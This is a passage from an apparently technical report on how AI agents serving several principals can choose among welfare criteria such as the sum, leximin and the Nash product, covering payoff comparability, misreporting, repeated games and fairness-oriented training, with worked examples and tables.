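An advocate can use a welfare criterion to predict how the other agent will bargain. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to bargain towards the largest product of gains, it can propose the fair coin and save time. If it learns that agent 2 maximises the sum, it can ask for B and get it. A principal may also impose a constraint on its agent, such as never taking more than two-thirds of the gains from a deal with a small supplier.

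A mediator may not favour a party because of who it is, and it shouldn't propose terms that are worse for either party than no agreement, or worse for both than other available terms. In the running example, B, S and the fair coin all pass these tests, so the parties still have to choose among them. If they ask the mediator to recommend a single outcome, it needs a complete ranking of the outcomes, and the social welfare criterion becomes its objective.

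For an allocator, loyalty and impartiality largely coincide. A housing authority's agent serves the authority by ranking applicants under the rule the authority has adopted, within discrimination law. Choosing that rule is up to the authority and the people it answers to. But a public body's agent can also be an advocate, as when the authority buys lifts for its buildings. Taxpayers could reasonably object if the agent overpaid out of concern for the manufacturer.

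An agent can also have principals on both sides. The Restatement allows a human agent to act for both parties to a deal if both consent, but the agent must tell each that it also acts for the other and deal fairly with both. Customer service puts AI agents in a similar position. Askell and colleagues count as principals both the "operator", which builds a product on Claude, and the user who talks to it. If an airline uses Claude to handle refund claims, the passenger is therefore a principal, and the passage on negotiating with non-principals doesn't apply. The operator's instructions generally carry more weight, although users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. OpenAI likewise acknowledged in 2025 that users' goals may differ from the developer's, and gave the developer's messages greater authority. This order of authority determines whom the agent should obey when instructions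 conflict, but not how much the passenger should get if the airline authorises refunds of up to $300 and leaves the amount to the agent.

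## Whether payoffs can be compared between parties

An agent that uses a welfare criterion to divide a refund has to weigh the passenger's benefit against the airline's cost. In the running example, the sum and the minimum do this by counting a unit of payoff the same for either principal. Dividing all of the first principal's payoffs by four shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

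| | Original payoffs | First principal's payoffs divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| Both play B | (4,1) | (1,1) |
| Both play S | (2,2) | (0.5,2) |
| Shared fair coin | (3,1.5) | (0.75,1.5) |
| Largest sum | B | S |
| Largest minimum | S | B |
| Largest product | coin | coin |

Rescaling agent 1's payoffs does not change how it ranks lotteries, so neither agent has a reason to act differently. But maximizing the sum now selects the outcome that maximizing the minimum selected before, and vice versa.

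Such a change is easy to make by accident, because rewards in an AI system have no natural unit. One developer may score a completed sale as 1 and another as 100, but both are asking for the same behaviour if all their other rewards are in the same proportion. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged. However, the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total in equilibrium, a common measure of how much a group loses through self-interest, rises from 1.5 to about 1.63. If the players' payoffs are multiplied together instead of added, the ratio stays at 2.25.

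### What each criterion has to compare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (whether one party is worse off than another) from comparisons of units (whether one party's gain is larger than another's loss).

The sum needs only the second kind. If we add 10 to all of the second principal's payoffs, B becomes (4,11) and S becomes (2,12). Every gain and loss stays the same size, so the sum still selects B. But the first principal is now the worse off in both outcomes, so leximin switches from S to B. If we instead replace the 4 in the original game with 2.5, the order of the payoffs does not change and leximin still selects S, but the sum switches from B to S.

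| Criterion | Compares gains between parties | Compares levels between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | yes | no |
| Maximin and leximin | no | yes |
| Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky | no | no |

The rules in the last row need a disagreement point instead.

d'Aspremont and Gevers, whose theorems link the sum to comparable gains and leximin to comparable levels, started from the case in which neither comparison is possible. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this view in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. Arrow proved that if a ranking of three or more outcomes respects unanimous preferences and judges each pair of outcomes without reference to any other, it must always follow the same single person. With two principals, a short argument shows why an impartial ranking is impossible:

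1. Principal 1 prefers (4,1) and principal 2 prefers (2,2). By changing the unit and zero point of each principal's payoffs, we can turn this pair into any other pair on which they disagree in the same way. If units and zero points mean nothing, the ranking must settle all these disputes alike.
2. An impartial ranking cannot always side with the same principal, so it must call every dispute a tie.
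3. Then (4,1) ties with (2,2), and (2,2) ties with (5,1.5). But both principals prefer (5,1.5) to (4,1), so the ranking contradicts itself.

The product avoids this problem by measuring each principal's gain from a third outcome, the disagreement point. Moving from B to S halves principal 1's gain and doubles principal 2's, whatever the units, so the product stays the same.

The Nash product therefore still trades off the parties' payoffs, by weighting equal proportional changes equally. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call payoffs comparable when a single unit can measure all of them. They show that Harsanyi's sum, the Nash product, and a sum of payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 all add up comparable payoffs, but in different units. Choosing a unit requires further economic or moral reasons.

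Whether a rule should ignore rescaling is also debatable. Dividing principal 1's payoffs by four might mean that a developer changed the units, or that principal 1 now has only a quarter as much at stake. The product gives the same answer in both cases. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) objects that the usual mathematical conditions cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of unit. Because the numbers are arbitrary, there is good reason to ignore a change of unit, but that reason does not apply to a change in the stakes.

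### A procedure for choosing a rule

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) turns the theorems into a procedure for engineers. The designer first decides which comparisons between the parties are justified, then selects a rule that uses only those comparisons and applies it. The designer can also start from a preferred rule and work out what information it would require.

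Shilov and colleagues first consider irrigation. Crops, soils and seasons differ so much that a regulator cannot tell whether one farmer's gain from extra water is larger than another's, which favors using the product of the farmers' gains as the criterion. Farmers also hold different water rights, so Shilov and colleagues drop impartiality and give each farmer's gain an exponent equal to that farmer's rights. If benefits rise in proportion to water and the starting point is no water, each farmer gets a share in proportion to their rights, which is how many places already divide water.

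Suppose farmer 1 holds three-quarters of the rights and gets a benefit of 2 from each unit of water, while farmer 2 gets 1. Maximising the weighted product gives farmer 1 three-quarters of the water. Maximising the sum would give farmer 1 all of it, and equalising the benefits would give farmer 1 only a third. If the regulator had overestimated farmer 1's benefit per unit, the last two allocations could be wrong, but the first would not change.

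In their second case, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last stretch of a journey, where each takes either a fast or a slow road. If only gains and losses are comparable, the rule is to minimise total delay, and it doesn't matter who gets the fast road. If levels are comparable too, the designer can give extra weight to the longest delay, which compensates long-distance commuters for time lost earlier. If neither is comparable, the rule is to maximise the product of each commuter's improvement over uncontrolled traffic.

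Everyone's delay is measured in minutes, but Shilov and colleagues suggest that delays might still be non-comparable because long-distance commuters chose larger homes over shorter journeys. That is a moral reason for disregarding a measurable difference. The procedure usefully makes this judgement explicit, but the designer still has to make it. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) applies the same framework to cuts in electricity generation.

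### Scaling each party's payoffs from 0 to 1

One proposed fix, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to scale each party's payoffs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, then add them up. In the running example, this makes the game symmetric, and B and S tie at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The coin gives each principal 0.75, which is best on the minimum and the product and ties with B and S on the sum, so every criterion accepts it.

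The result depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. Suppose the agents could also choose an outcome worth (−4,0), which neither wants. Principal 1's payoffs now range from −4 to 4, so B scores 1 and S scores 0.75. Principal 2's scores do not change. The totals are now 1.5 for B and 1.75 for S, so adding the unwanted outcome has broken the tie. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag avoid this by counting only outcomes that every party likes at least as much as disagreement. Agents also have to use the same scale. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different values, argues that the agents reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

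A more serious objection is that scaling hides differences in need, as the example of the sick child illustrated. If an ambulance service and the owner of a holiday caravan compete for the last appointment at a garage, each scores 1 for getting it and 0 for missing it. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists fairness among the reasons for scaling, because scaling resembles giving each voter one vote. An equal say is a sensible aim for two firms that share a radio channel, but it is hard to defend when the ambulance service needs the appointment more than the caravan owner does.

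Extending the scale to outcomes that are not available would also help here, but someone has to choose those outcomes. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. They recommend scaling over the available options in bargaining and over all possible outcomes in public policy.

### Money and years of life

Money is a common unit for trade between firms, but it works less well between people. Peitler and Schlag imagine a monopolist that charges students $20 and adults $35, and would charge everyone $30 if the law banned separate prices. The ban would cut the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so it would increase the sum in dollars. On a scale where 1 is the benefit each group would get if the firm charged only its costs, the students' benefit would fall from 0.25 to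 0.06 and the adults' would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equal in size, the ban would lower the scaled sum. The adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but such payments rarely happen.

Measuring payoffs in money can itself affect which option ranks higher. Suppose an allocator can give either an hour of computing time to principal 1 or $2 to principal 2. An hour is worth $3 to principal 1 and $0.50 to principal 2. The first option is worth more in dollars (3 versus 2), but the second is worth more in hours (4 versus 1). Caradonna and Raines likewise show that adding up money measures can reverse the ranking of two tax reforms that raise equal revenue.

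A physical measure, such as years of life, can make both gains and levels comparable. Suppose a single dose of medicine could let one patient live to 25 instead of 20, or another live to 78 instead of 70. The sum favours the older patient, who would gain eight years rather than five, while leximin favours the younger, who would otherwise have the shorter life. More information about the payoffs would not resolve this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that, with full comparability and a few other conditions, a ranking must be either leximin or essentially the sum.

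### Misreported payoffs

Agents that know which rule will apply can tailor their reports to it. The table shows principal 1's true expected payoff in the running example if agent 1 is honest, if it claims that S is worth 1 instead of 2, and if it claims to have an outside alternative worth 1. Agent 2 is always honest, and a coin flip settles ties.

| Rule | Honest | Understates S | Invents an alternative |
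|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leximin | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Nash product | 3 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| Sum after 0–1 scaling from the disagreement point | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The sum appears safe only because agent 1 already gets its favourite outcome. Agent 2 could claim that S is worth 4 to its principal when it is really worth 2. S would then have the higher total, 6 to 5, and principal 2 would get 2 instead of 1.

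Aziz notes that scaling prevents an agent from gaining by multiplying all its payoffs, and using the product of payoffs prevents this too. Under either method, an agent can still lie about how its second choice compares with its first. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) points out that under the egalitarian rule, a party can gain by exaggerating the value of what it gives up or by understating its own benefit. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that an agent can still gain by misreporting under the Nash rule even when reports are limited to 0 or 1.

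*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mediator that never sees payoffs. It asks each agent which way it would like to move the current proposal, and gives more weight to agents that are further from their favourite outcome. If a buyer wants a price of $40 and a seller wants $60, the mediator settles on $50, however steeply either side's payoff rises as the price nears its favourite. This removes distortions in the payoff numbers, but the mediator now compares distances instead of payoffs. An agent could also lie about its favourite price.

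Changing the rule will not entirely prevent misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule that can select any of three or more outcomes, always names one winner and accepts every possible ranking is either dictatorial or open to profitable misreporting. Some defenders of voting rules reply that people rarely know enough about others' preferences, or calculate well enough, to exploit this. Calculation is a weaker obstacle for software agents. Records that a third party can check, such as invoices or a written offer from another buyer, are better protection.

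### Whose welfare the numbers describe

Even honestly reported numbers may not measure the principals' payoffs, because an agent may act on a reward its developer chose as a substitute. Gupta and colleagues note that hand-made rewards and rewards learned from human feedback can preserve the order of someone's preferences while distorting their strength. Under the standard training method described earlier, an answer that 90 per cent of people prefer to another gets a reward about 2.2 higher, and one that 60 per cent prefer gets a reward about 0.4 higher. These differences measure how much the raters agree, so adding two companies' rewards would not give the total benefit to their principals.

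Asking users to report their own welfare only partly solves the problem. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) assumes that people report their welfare on a bounded scale, but stresses that this does not make welfare measurable or comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that comparisons are harder to justify if welfare means pleasure, which each person feels only from the inside, than if it means satisfied preferences or access to resources. Preference satisfaction raises the problem of expensive tastes, since someone content only with champagne would seem to need more than someone happy with water. A firm has no feelings to compare, so its profit may be an adequate measure of its payoff. An airline's agent dealing with a passenger may therefore have to compare the airline's dollars with a harm such as the passenger missing a funeral.

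### What would settle the matter in practice

The designer first needs to know what the payoffs measure and whether anyone can check them. Two haulage firms sharing a loading bay can document the cost of a late delivery, so a sum in dollars is reasonable. A clinic can often tell which patient is sicker without knowing how much treatment would help each, which is enough for maximin but not for the sum. Two neighbours who want quiet at different hours may have no agreed unit, so the product or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is easier to defend, provided they accept a starting point.

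A rough comparison is sometimes enough. Suppose everyone agrees that a unit of payoff in the running example matters between 0.8 and 3 times as much for principal 1 as for principal 2. Even if they disagree about the exact ratio, they can agree that the sum selects B, because it does so at any ratio above 0.5. The minimum is more sensitive to the ratio. It selects S if the ratio is 1 or more, but at 0.8 it selects a lottery with about a 15 per cent chance of B. A designer can therefore try the whole range of plausible ratios first, and needs a more precise measure only if the recommendation changes within that range.

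## What the criteria recommend in one-shot and repeated games

A criterion's recommendation depends on what the agents can do, even when everyone agrees on how to compare payoffs. Agents that meet once have fewer options than agents that can sign a contract, toss a shared coin or meet again. Suppose two firms share a computer cluster that runs one large job far more efficiently than two small ones. Each firm's agent can cooperate by holding back, or defect by taking all the capacity it can get.

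| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (3,3) | (0,8) |
| Agent 1 defects | (8,0) | (1,1) |

As in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets more for its principal by defecting, whatever the other does (8 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). But here the total payoff is larger when only one agent defects (8) than when both cooperate (6). Some definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such games.

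### A single encounter

Suppose the agents meet once and each must pick a definite action. If they reach no agreement, both defect, so the disagreement point is (1,1).

| Criterion | Both cooperate: (3,3) | One defects: (8,0) | Both defect: (1,1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 8 | 2 | (8,0) or (0,8) |
| Minimum | 3 | 0 | 1 | (3,3) |
| Product of gains | 4 | ruled out, since one party loses | 0 | (3,3) |

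The sum sacrifices one principal to reach a total of 8, and it leaves open which one, because (8,0) and (0,8) tie. The minimum and the product both select mutual cooperation. (Agents without a shared coin could do slightly better by randomising separately. If each cooperates with probability 3/4, each principal can expect 3.25.)

None of these choices is an equilibrium. At (3,3), either agent can raise its principal's payoff to 8 by defecting, and at (8,0), agent 2 can raise its principal's payoff from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it has the smallest total payoff of the four outcomes. In the running example, B and S are both equilibria, so agents that share a criterion have no reason to depart from the one it selects. A shared criterion is not enough in this game, because it ranks the outcomes without changing what an agent gains by defecting.

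A mediator or a contract can change that. *CoopEval* (2026) proves that either device can make an outcome an equilibrium if that outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game. A mediator could offer to act for both agents on the cluster. If both accept, it cooperates for both, and if only one accepts, it defects for that one. An agent that refuses then gets its principal at most 1, so both agents do best to accept, which gets each principal 3. A contract could instead require a lone defector to pay the other side more than 5, leaving the defector with less than 3.

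The theorem does not cover (8,0), because that outcome is worse for principal 2 than mutual defection. Agent 2 would not hand its decision to a mediator that planned to choose (8,0). But it would accept a mediator that tossed a fair coin, after both agents had committed, to decide which principal gets the 8, because each principal's expected payoff before the toss is 4. The agents can therefore reach the largest total by voluntary agreement, as long as they commit before they know which principal will lose.

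An outsider can also change how agents behave by adding rewards to the game. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies how a designer with a limited budget can do this so that the game's equilibria have a desired property. In one example, two delivery robots cross a small grid by equally short routes, and both may settle on routes through the same square, where they can collide. A reward for using a particular route can steer them apart. The designer may also care about the sum or the minimum of the robots' payoffs.

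In the cluster example, subsidizing the outcome that maximizes the sum costs much less than subsidizing the one that maximizes the minimum. The designer can make (8,0) an equilibrium by paying principal 2 just 1 to hold back. To make (3,3) an equilibrium, it has to pay each principal 5, or 10 in all, because each could get 8 by defecting alone. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium unless the designer also promises more than 1 to an agent that cooperates alone. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore distinguish between making some equilibrium acceptable and making all of them acceptable.

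### Fair chances or fair results

If both agents can see the same coin flip, they can use it to choose which of them defects. The expected payoffs are then (4,4), which is better for both principals than the (3,3) from mutual cooperation. The smaller expected payoff rises from 3 to 4 and the product of expected gains from 4 to 9, while the sum is 8, the same as for (8,0). The coin flip is therefore acceptable under all three criteria if we apply them to expected payoffs. But after the flip, one principal has 8 and the other has nothing. If we take the minimum payoff in each outcome and then average, the coin flip scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 3.

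Economists call the first approach *ex ante* (judging prospects before the outcome is known) and the second *ex post* (judging the results). The two approaches always give the same answer when the criterion is the sum, because the average of a total equals the sum of the averages of its parts.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to that indifference in a 1967 critique of Harsanyi. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, restate his example with two people and two policies. The first policy gives the first person 1 and the second person 0, and the other policy does the reverse. Choosing the first policy outright has the same expected total as tossing a coin between the two. Diamond thought basic fairness favoured the coin toss, since it gives the second person a chance.

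Harsanyi assumes that the social ranking follows expected utility theory, whose independence axiom rules out this preference, just as it ruled out the Nash product's preference for a coin flip. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes Harsanyi's reply that people who act for others must meet, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include the independence axiom. The paper adds that Harsanyi's premises prevent society from being more cautious about risk than its members are, which is an odd result for a higher standard.

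A problem for Diamond's objection is that the loser of the coin toss ends up where the certain choice would have left them, and could ask for another toss on the same grounds. Anyone who defends the toss has to believe that having had a chance still matters after losing. Many people believe this about lotteries for scarce medical treatment or military service, but it implies that final payoffs are not all that matters.

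Others object that a fair chance is not enough. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Harsanyi's rule treats people equally before they know their positions but does nothing to prevent extreme inequality afterwards, whereas maximin protects whoever ends up worst off. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) reports an argument by the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that agreement once the outcome is known matters more than agreement beforehand. On the cluster, the agent that lost the toss would prefer, after losing, that both had cooperated.

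But choosing (3,3) to equalize results shares prioritarianism's drawback of rejecting a gamble that both principals prefer. Rejecting the gamble may be right for a government if it could leave a citizen destitute. It is much harder to justify for an agent whose principal understands the gamble and wants to take it.

The choice of criterion can depend on whether a lottery is possible, as it does in the system for writing consensus statements that Blair and Larson (2026) describe in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and the person's payoff from a statement is the probability the model assigns to it. When the system may draw a statement at random, it uses the lottery that maximises the product of expected payoffs. When it must produce a single statement, it searches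 for the one that maximises the payoff of the least satisfied person.

The lottery chosen by the product is in the ex-ante core. This means that if each group of participants controlled a share of the probability equal to its share of the membership, no group could use its share to make one member better off and none worse off. On the cluster, principal 2 could block (8,0), because putting its half of the probability on (0,8) would give it an expected 4 instead of 0. Either principal could block (3,3) in the same way, but neither could block the fair coin. In a simulation with 81 possible statements, Blair and Larson found that groups could improve on the sum's choice by larger factors as opinions became more polarised, but no group could improve on the product's lottery.

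This guarantee covers chances and no longer holds once participants are given a single text, so the satisfaction of the least satisfied participant is a natural replacement. Blair and Larson measured how badly a statement fitted that participant using perplexity, which is lower when the participant's model gives the statement a higher probability. Building the statement a few words at a time and keeping the versions that scored best gave a perplexity of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four complete drafts. However, perplexity is a rough guide to satisfaction, since the models' probabilities had a fairly low correlation with people's own ratings of statements.

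### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can have both fair chances and fair results. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller assigns a task to two agents in each of two rounds. Doing the task alone costs an agent 10, and splitting it costs each agent 8. The controller wants to keep the largest cost low, but it can apply this aim to each round or to the two-round totals, and to average or actual costs. The table gives the resulting scores, where lower is better and single-round scores are added together.

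| Assignment | Each round, average costs | Each round, actual costs | Totals, average costs | Totals, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each round | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for the first round, then swap | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Tossing a coin each round scores badly in the last column because half the time it gives both tasks to the same agent. Tossing once and then swapping avoids this, and is best or tied for best unless the controller requires equality within every round. Meeting that requirement means splitting the task both times, which gives the two agents a total cost of 32, compared with 20 for every other assignment. Under the sum criterion, all four ways of scoring give the same result, so the last three assignments tie.

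On the cluster, taking turns means agent 1 defects in odd rounds and agent 2 defects in even rounds, while the other holds back. Over many rounds, each principal averages about 4. This is better than (3,3) on the sum, the minimum and the product, and neither principal has to accept a permanent loss.

Taking turns can also be an equilibrium. Suppose both agents defect forever if either of them grabs capacity out of turn. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the principals are more patient or more certain that the game will continue. The temptation to cheat arises when it is an agent's turn to hold back:

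1. If the agent holds back, its principal gets 0 now, 8 in the next round, 0 in the one after and so on. This is worth 8δ + 8δ³ + 8δ⁵ + …, which equals 8δ/(1 − δ²).
2. If the agent defects, its principal gets 1 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ).
3. Holding back is at least as good if 8δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives 8δ ≥ 1 + δ, so δ must be at least 1/7.

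An agent whose turn it is to defect has no reason to do anything else. The same reasoning shows how patient agents must be for the same threat to sustain other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Long-run average payoffs | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | (3,3) | 5/7 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | (4,4) | 1/4 |
| Take turns | about (4,4) | 1/7 |

Mutual cooperation needs the most patience because each agent could gain 5 by defecting in any round, while an agent waiting its turn could gain only 1. A coin toss needs more patience than taking turns because the loser cannot be sure of winning the next toss.

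Discounting makes the first turn more valuable. The principal that goes first averages 8/(1 + δ) per round, and the other averages 8δ/(1 + δ). With a discount factor of 0.9, the averages are about 4.21 and 3.79, but at 1/7 they are 7 and 1. A coin toss gives both principals the same chance of going first. Below a discount factor of 3/5, the second principal averages less than 3, so mutual cooperation would rank higher by the minimum, but agents that impatient cannot sustain it. Wherever the threat can sustain mutual cooperation, taking turns gives both principals more than mutual cooperation does.

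Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey connect turn-taking to "random dictatorship", in which a group picks a member by lot and follows that member's wishes. If the group repeats this and members take turns, everyone eventually gets to choose. Taking turns also avoids comparing one member's payoffs with another's.

The criteria agree when this game is repeated because it is symmetric and taking turns raises the total. In the running example, however, alternating between B and S gives an average of (3, 1.5), the same as the fair coin. The sum still selects B in every round, and leximin still selects S.

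### The folk theorem

The threat of permanent defection can sustain many arrangements besides equal turns. For example, agent 1 could take the cluster in three rounds out of four. The average payoffs would be (6,2), and principal 2 would still do better than under mutual defection. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) states that rational agents in a one-shot game can reach only payoff profiles that correspond to an equilibrium, but in a repeated game they can sustain any feasible profile above a certain threshold.

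In the best-known version of the theorem, each party's threshold is its minmax value, the payoff it can secure even if the others try to minimize it. On the cluster this value is 1 for both principals, since an agent that defects gets at least 1 and cannot get more if the other also defects. The feasible profiles, which are the averages that some pattern of play can produce, fill a triangle with corners at (8,0), (0,8) and (1,1). Sufficiently patient agents can sustain any profile in this triangle that gives both principals more than 1. These profiles include every division of a total of 8 that lies between (7,1) and (1,7).

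The proof follows the same plan as the turn-taking example. The agents agree on a pattern of play that produces the desired averages, and they punish anyone who departs from it. A patient agent complies because a single gain cannot make up for a long punishment. The agents must observe what the others did. If they see only a noisy signal, they will sometimes punish an innocent partner, and every mistaken punishment reduces the gains from cooperation.

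Repetition therefore makes cooperation compatible with self-interest, but it also makes it harder to choose among outcomes. In a single encounter on the cluster, self-interest leads to one outcome, whereas in repeated play it is compatible with almost any division of the gains, and also with permanent defection, which wastes them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* concludes that reporting that two agents reached an equilibrium in such a game conveys almost nothing. Grounds for preferring one equilibrium to another, such as welfare or fairness, have to come from outside the concept of equilibrium. A shared criterion can supply them, as in the running example.

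The same monograph shows how easily a developer can determine by accident whether agents can sustain cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, needs at least 2/3 because it punishes each defection for only one round. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds cannot punish, so it can sustain only the one-shot equilibrium of mutual defection. If one learning method defects at a discount factor of 0.4 and another cooperates at 0.6, the difference may therefore come from the discount factor rather than the learning methods.

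### When one party would rather walk away

The folk theorem also limits what a criterion can achieve, because no self-interested party will keep to an arrangement that gives it less than its minmax value. Arrangements that give every party at least that much are called individually rational, and the one that maximizes the sum of payoffs may not be. Suppose a large customer and a small supplier trade every week. Rush orders give the customer 10 and the supplier 0, and regular orders give each 3. Either can secure 1 by dealing with someone else. Trading only in rush orders maximizes the sum, but it gives the supplier less than it could get elsewhere.

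If a share q of the orders are rush orders, the average payoffs are (3 + 7q, 3 − 3q). The total is 6 + 4q, so maximising the sum means placing rush orders every week. The supplier would then get 0 and leave.

| Rule | Share of rush orders | Customer and supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Largest sum that gives each at least 1 | 67% | (7.67, 1) | 8.67 |
| Largest product of gains over (1,1) | 19% | (4.33, 2.43) | 6.76 |
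| Largest minimum | 0% | (3, 3) | 6 |

In the second row, the supplier does equally well by staying or leaving, so the customer gets the whole benefit of the relationship. Maximizing the product divides that benefit between them, because (2 + 7q)(2 − 3q) is largest when q is 4/21. Maximizing the minimum gives up the most total payoff, since each rush order would add 7 to the customer's payoff and take only 3 from the supplier's.

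The second row also depends on the supplier being patient enough. Suppose chance decides each week whether the order is a rush order, and the supplier can refuse any order by ending the relationship. A supplier that accepts a rush order gives up a payoff of 1 that week in return for an average payoff of v in later weeks, so accepting is worthwhile only when its discount factor is at least 1/v. This threshold is about 0.41 for the product's arrangement and about 0.91 for one that gives the supplier 1.1. If v is exactly 1, no supplier that discounts the future at all would accept.

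A utilitarian can fairly reply that the supplier's option to walk away limits what the agents can achieve but doesn't make the supplier's payoff more valuable. For the utilitarian, the right policy is the one with the largest total payoff that both will accept, with a small margin for safety. The customer might also be able to pay the supplier. A payment of 3.5 for each rush order would give (6.5, 3.5), which both prefer to (3,3). Without payments, though, a self-interested supplier should not use an agent trained to maximise the sum.

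The sum can also neglect a principal because it discounts the future more heavily than others do. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers one agent that acts for several principals with different discount factors, and defines social welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. Suppose the agent can give a benefit of 8 to one of two principals in each round, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. In the first round, the benefit counts equally for both. In the second, it counts for 4 if it goes to the impatient principal and 7.2 if it goes to the patient one, and the ratio keeps growing. Maximizing the sum therefore gives the patient principal every round after the first. If the impatient principal's payoffs were multiplied by five, it would get the first three rounds and nothing afterwards. Taking turns would treat both far more evenly, but the discounted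 total would be only about 49, compared with the maximum of 80.

### Training agents on a product or a minimum

A developer who rejects the sum for such reasons makes training less convenient, because a product or minimum of long-run totals does not split into step-by-step rewards. With step-by-step rewards, an agent can choose well without keeping a record of how it reached its current situation.

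*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one step left. The agent can add 1 to either the first party's total or the second's.

| Totals so far | Add 1 to the first party | Add 1 to the second party | Better for the minimum and the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,2) | (11,2) | (10,3) | second |
| (2,10) | (3,10) | (2,11) | first |

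Under the sum, the two actions are equally good in both rows. Under the minimum and the product, the better action depends on what each party has already received, even though the agent's surroundings are the same. A fixed reward for helping the first party therefore cannot be right in both rows.

A developer could apply the criterion to each step separately. This would restore a reward for every step but change the aim. On the cluster, the minimum in each round is 3 under mutual cooperation and 0 under turn-taking, so an agent trained this way would learn to reject an arrangement that gives both principals more. Hall and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of a transport operator that divides four spare buses between a city and its suburbs over a week. When the operator equalised the benefits each day, both areas saved less waiting time over the week than when it looked at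 weekly totals.

The better remedy is to give the agent a record of each party's running total. Siddique and colleagues then reward each step by the amount it changes the criterion. If the totals are (10,2) and the criterion is the minimum, raising the second party's total by 1 earns a reward of 1, while raising the first party's earns nothing. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final value of the criterion, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. However, the agent has many more situations to learn about, because the same surroundings count as different situations when the totals differ.

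This method also promotes fair results rather than fair chances. Siddique and colleagues say they aim to apply the criterion to expected totals, but the rewards they derive add up to the criterion's average value on the actual totals. The two are equal when nothing is random. For a single coin toss on the cluster, the minimum of the expected payoffs is 4, while the average of the minimum payoffs is 0. A developer who cares about fair chances needs a different method. Hall and colleagues show that if the environment is fully known, a planner can find the best policy by choosing how often to take each action in each state, since those frequencies determine the expected totals.

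The minimum can also fail to protect the worst-off party when an agent plans repeatedly, even if each plan would protect that party. Many control systems make a plan for the coming hours, carry out its first step and then plan again. In a simulation of household energy by Hall and colleagues, a plan that minimised the largest total cost gave one household no energy from the grid at first and compensated it later. If each new plan postpones the compensation again, the household may never receive it. When the researchers reduced the capacity of one power line, repeated planning under the minimum put a heavier burden on the worst-hit household than the sum did. It also raised the total cost by 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the product.

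Siddique and colleagues tested an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. They kept an agent trained on the sum as it was and added a small network that adjusted the probabilities of its actions in favour of worse-off parties. In a model of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the rarer species at higher numbers than either the original agents or agents trained on a fairness criterion from the start. The results for harvesting four kinds of crop were much less encouraging. The figures below are for agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

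| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the worst crop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 |
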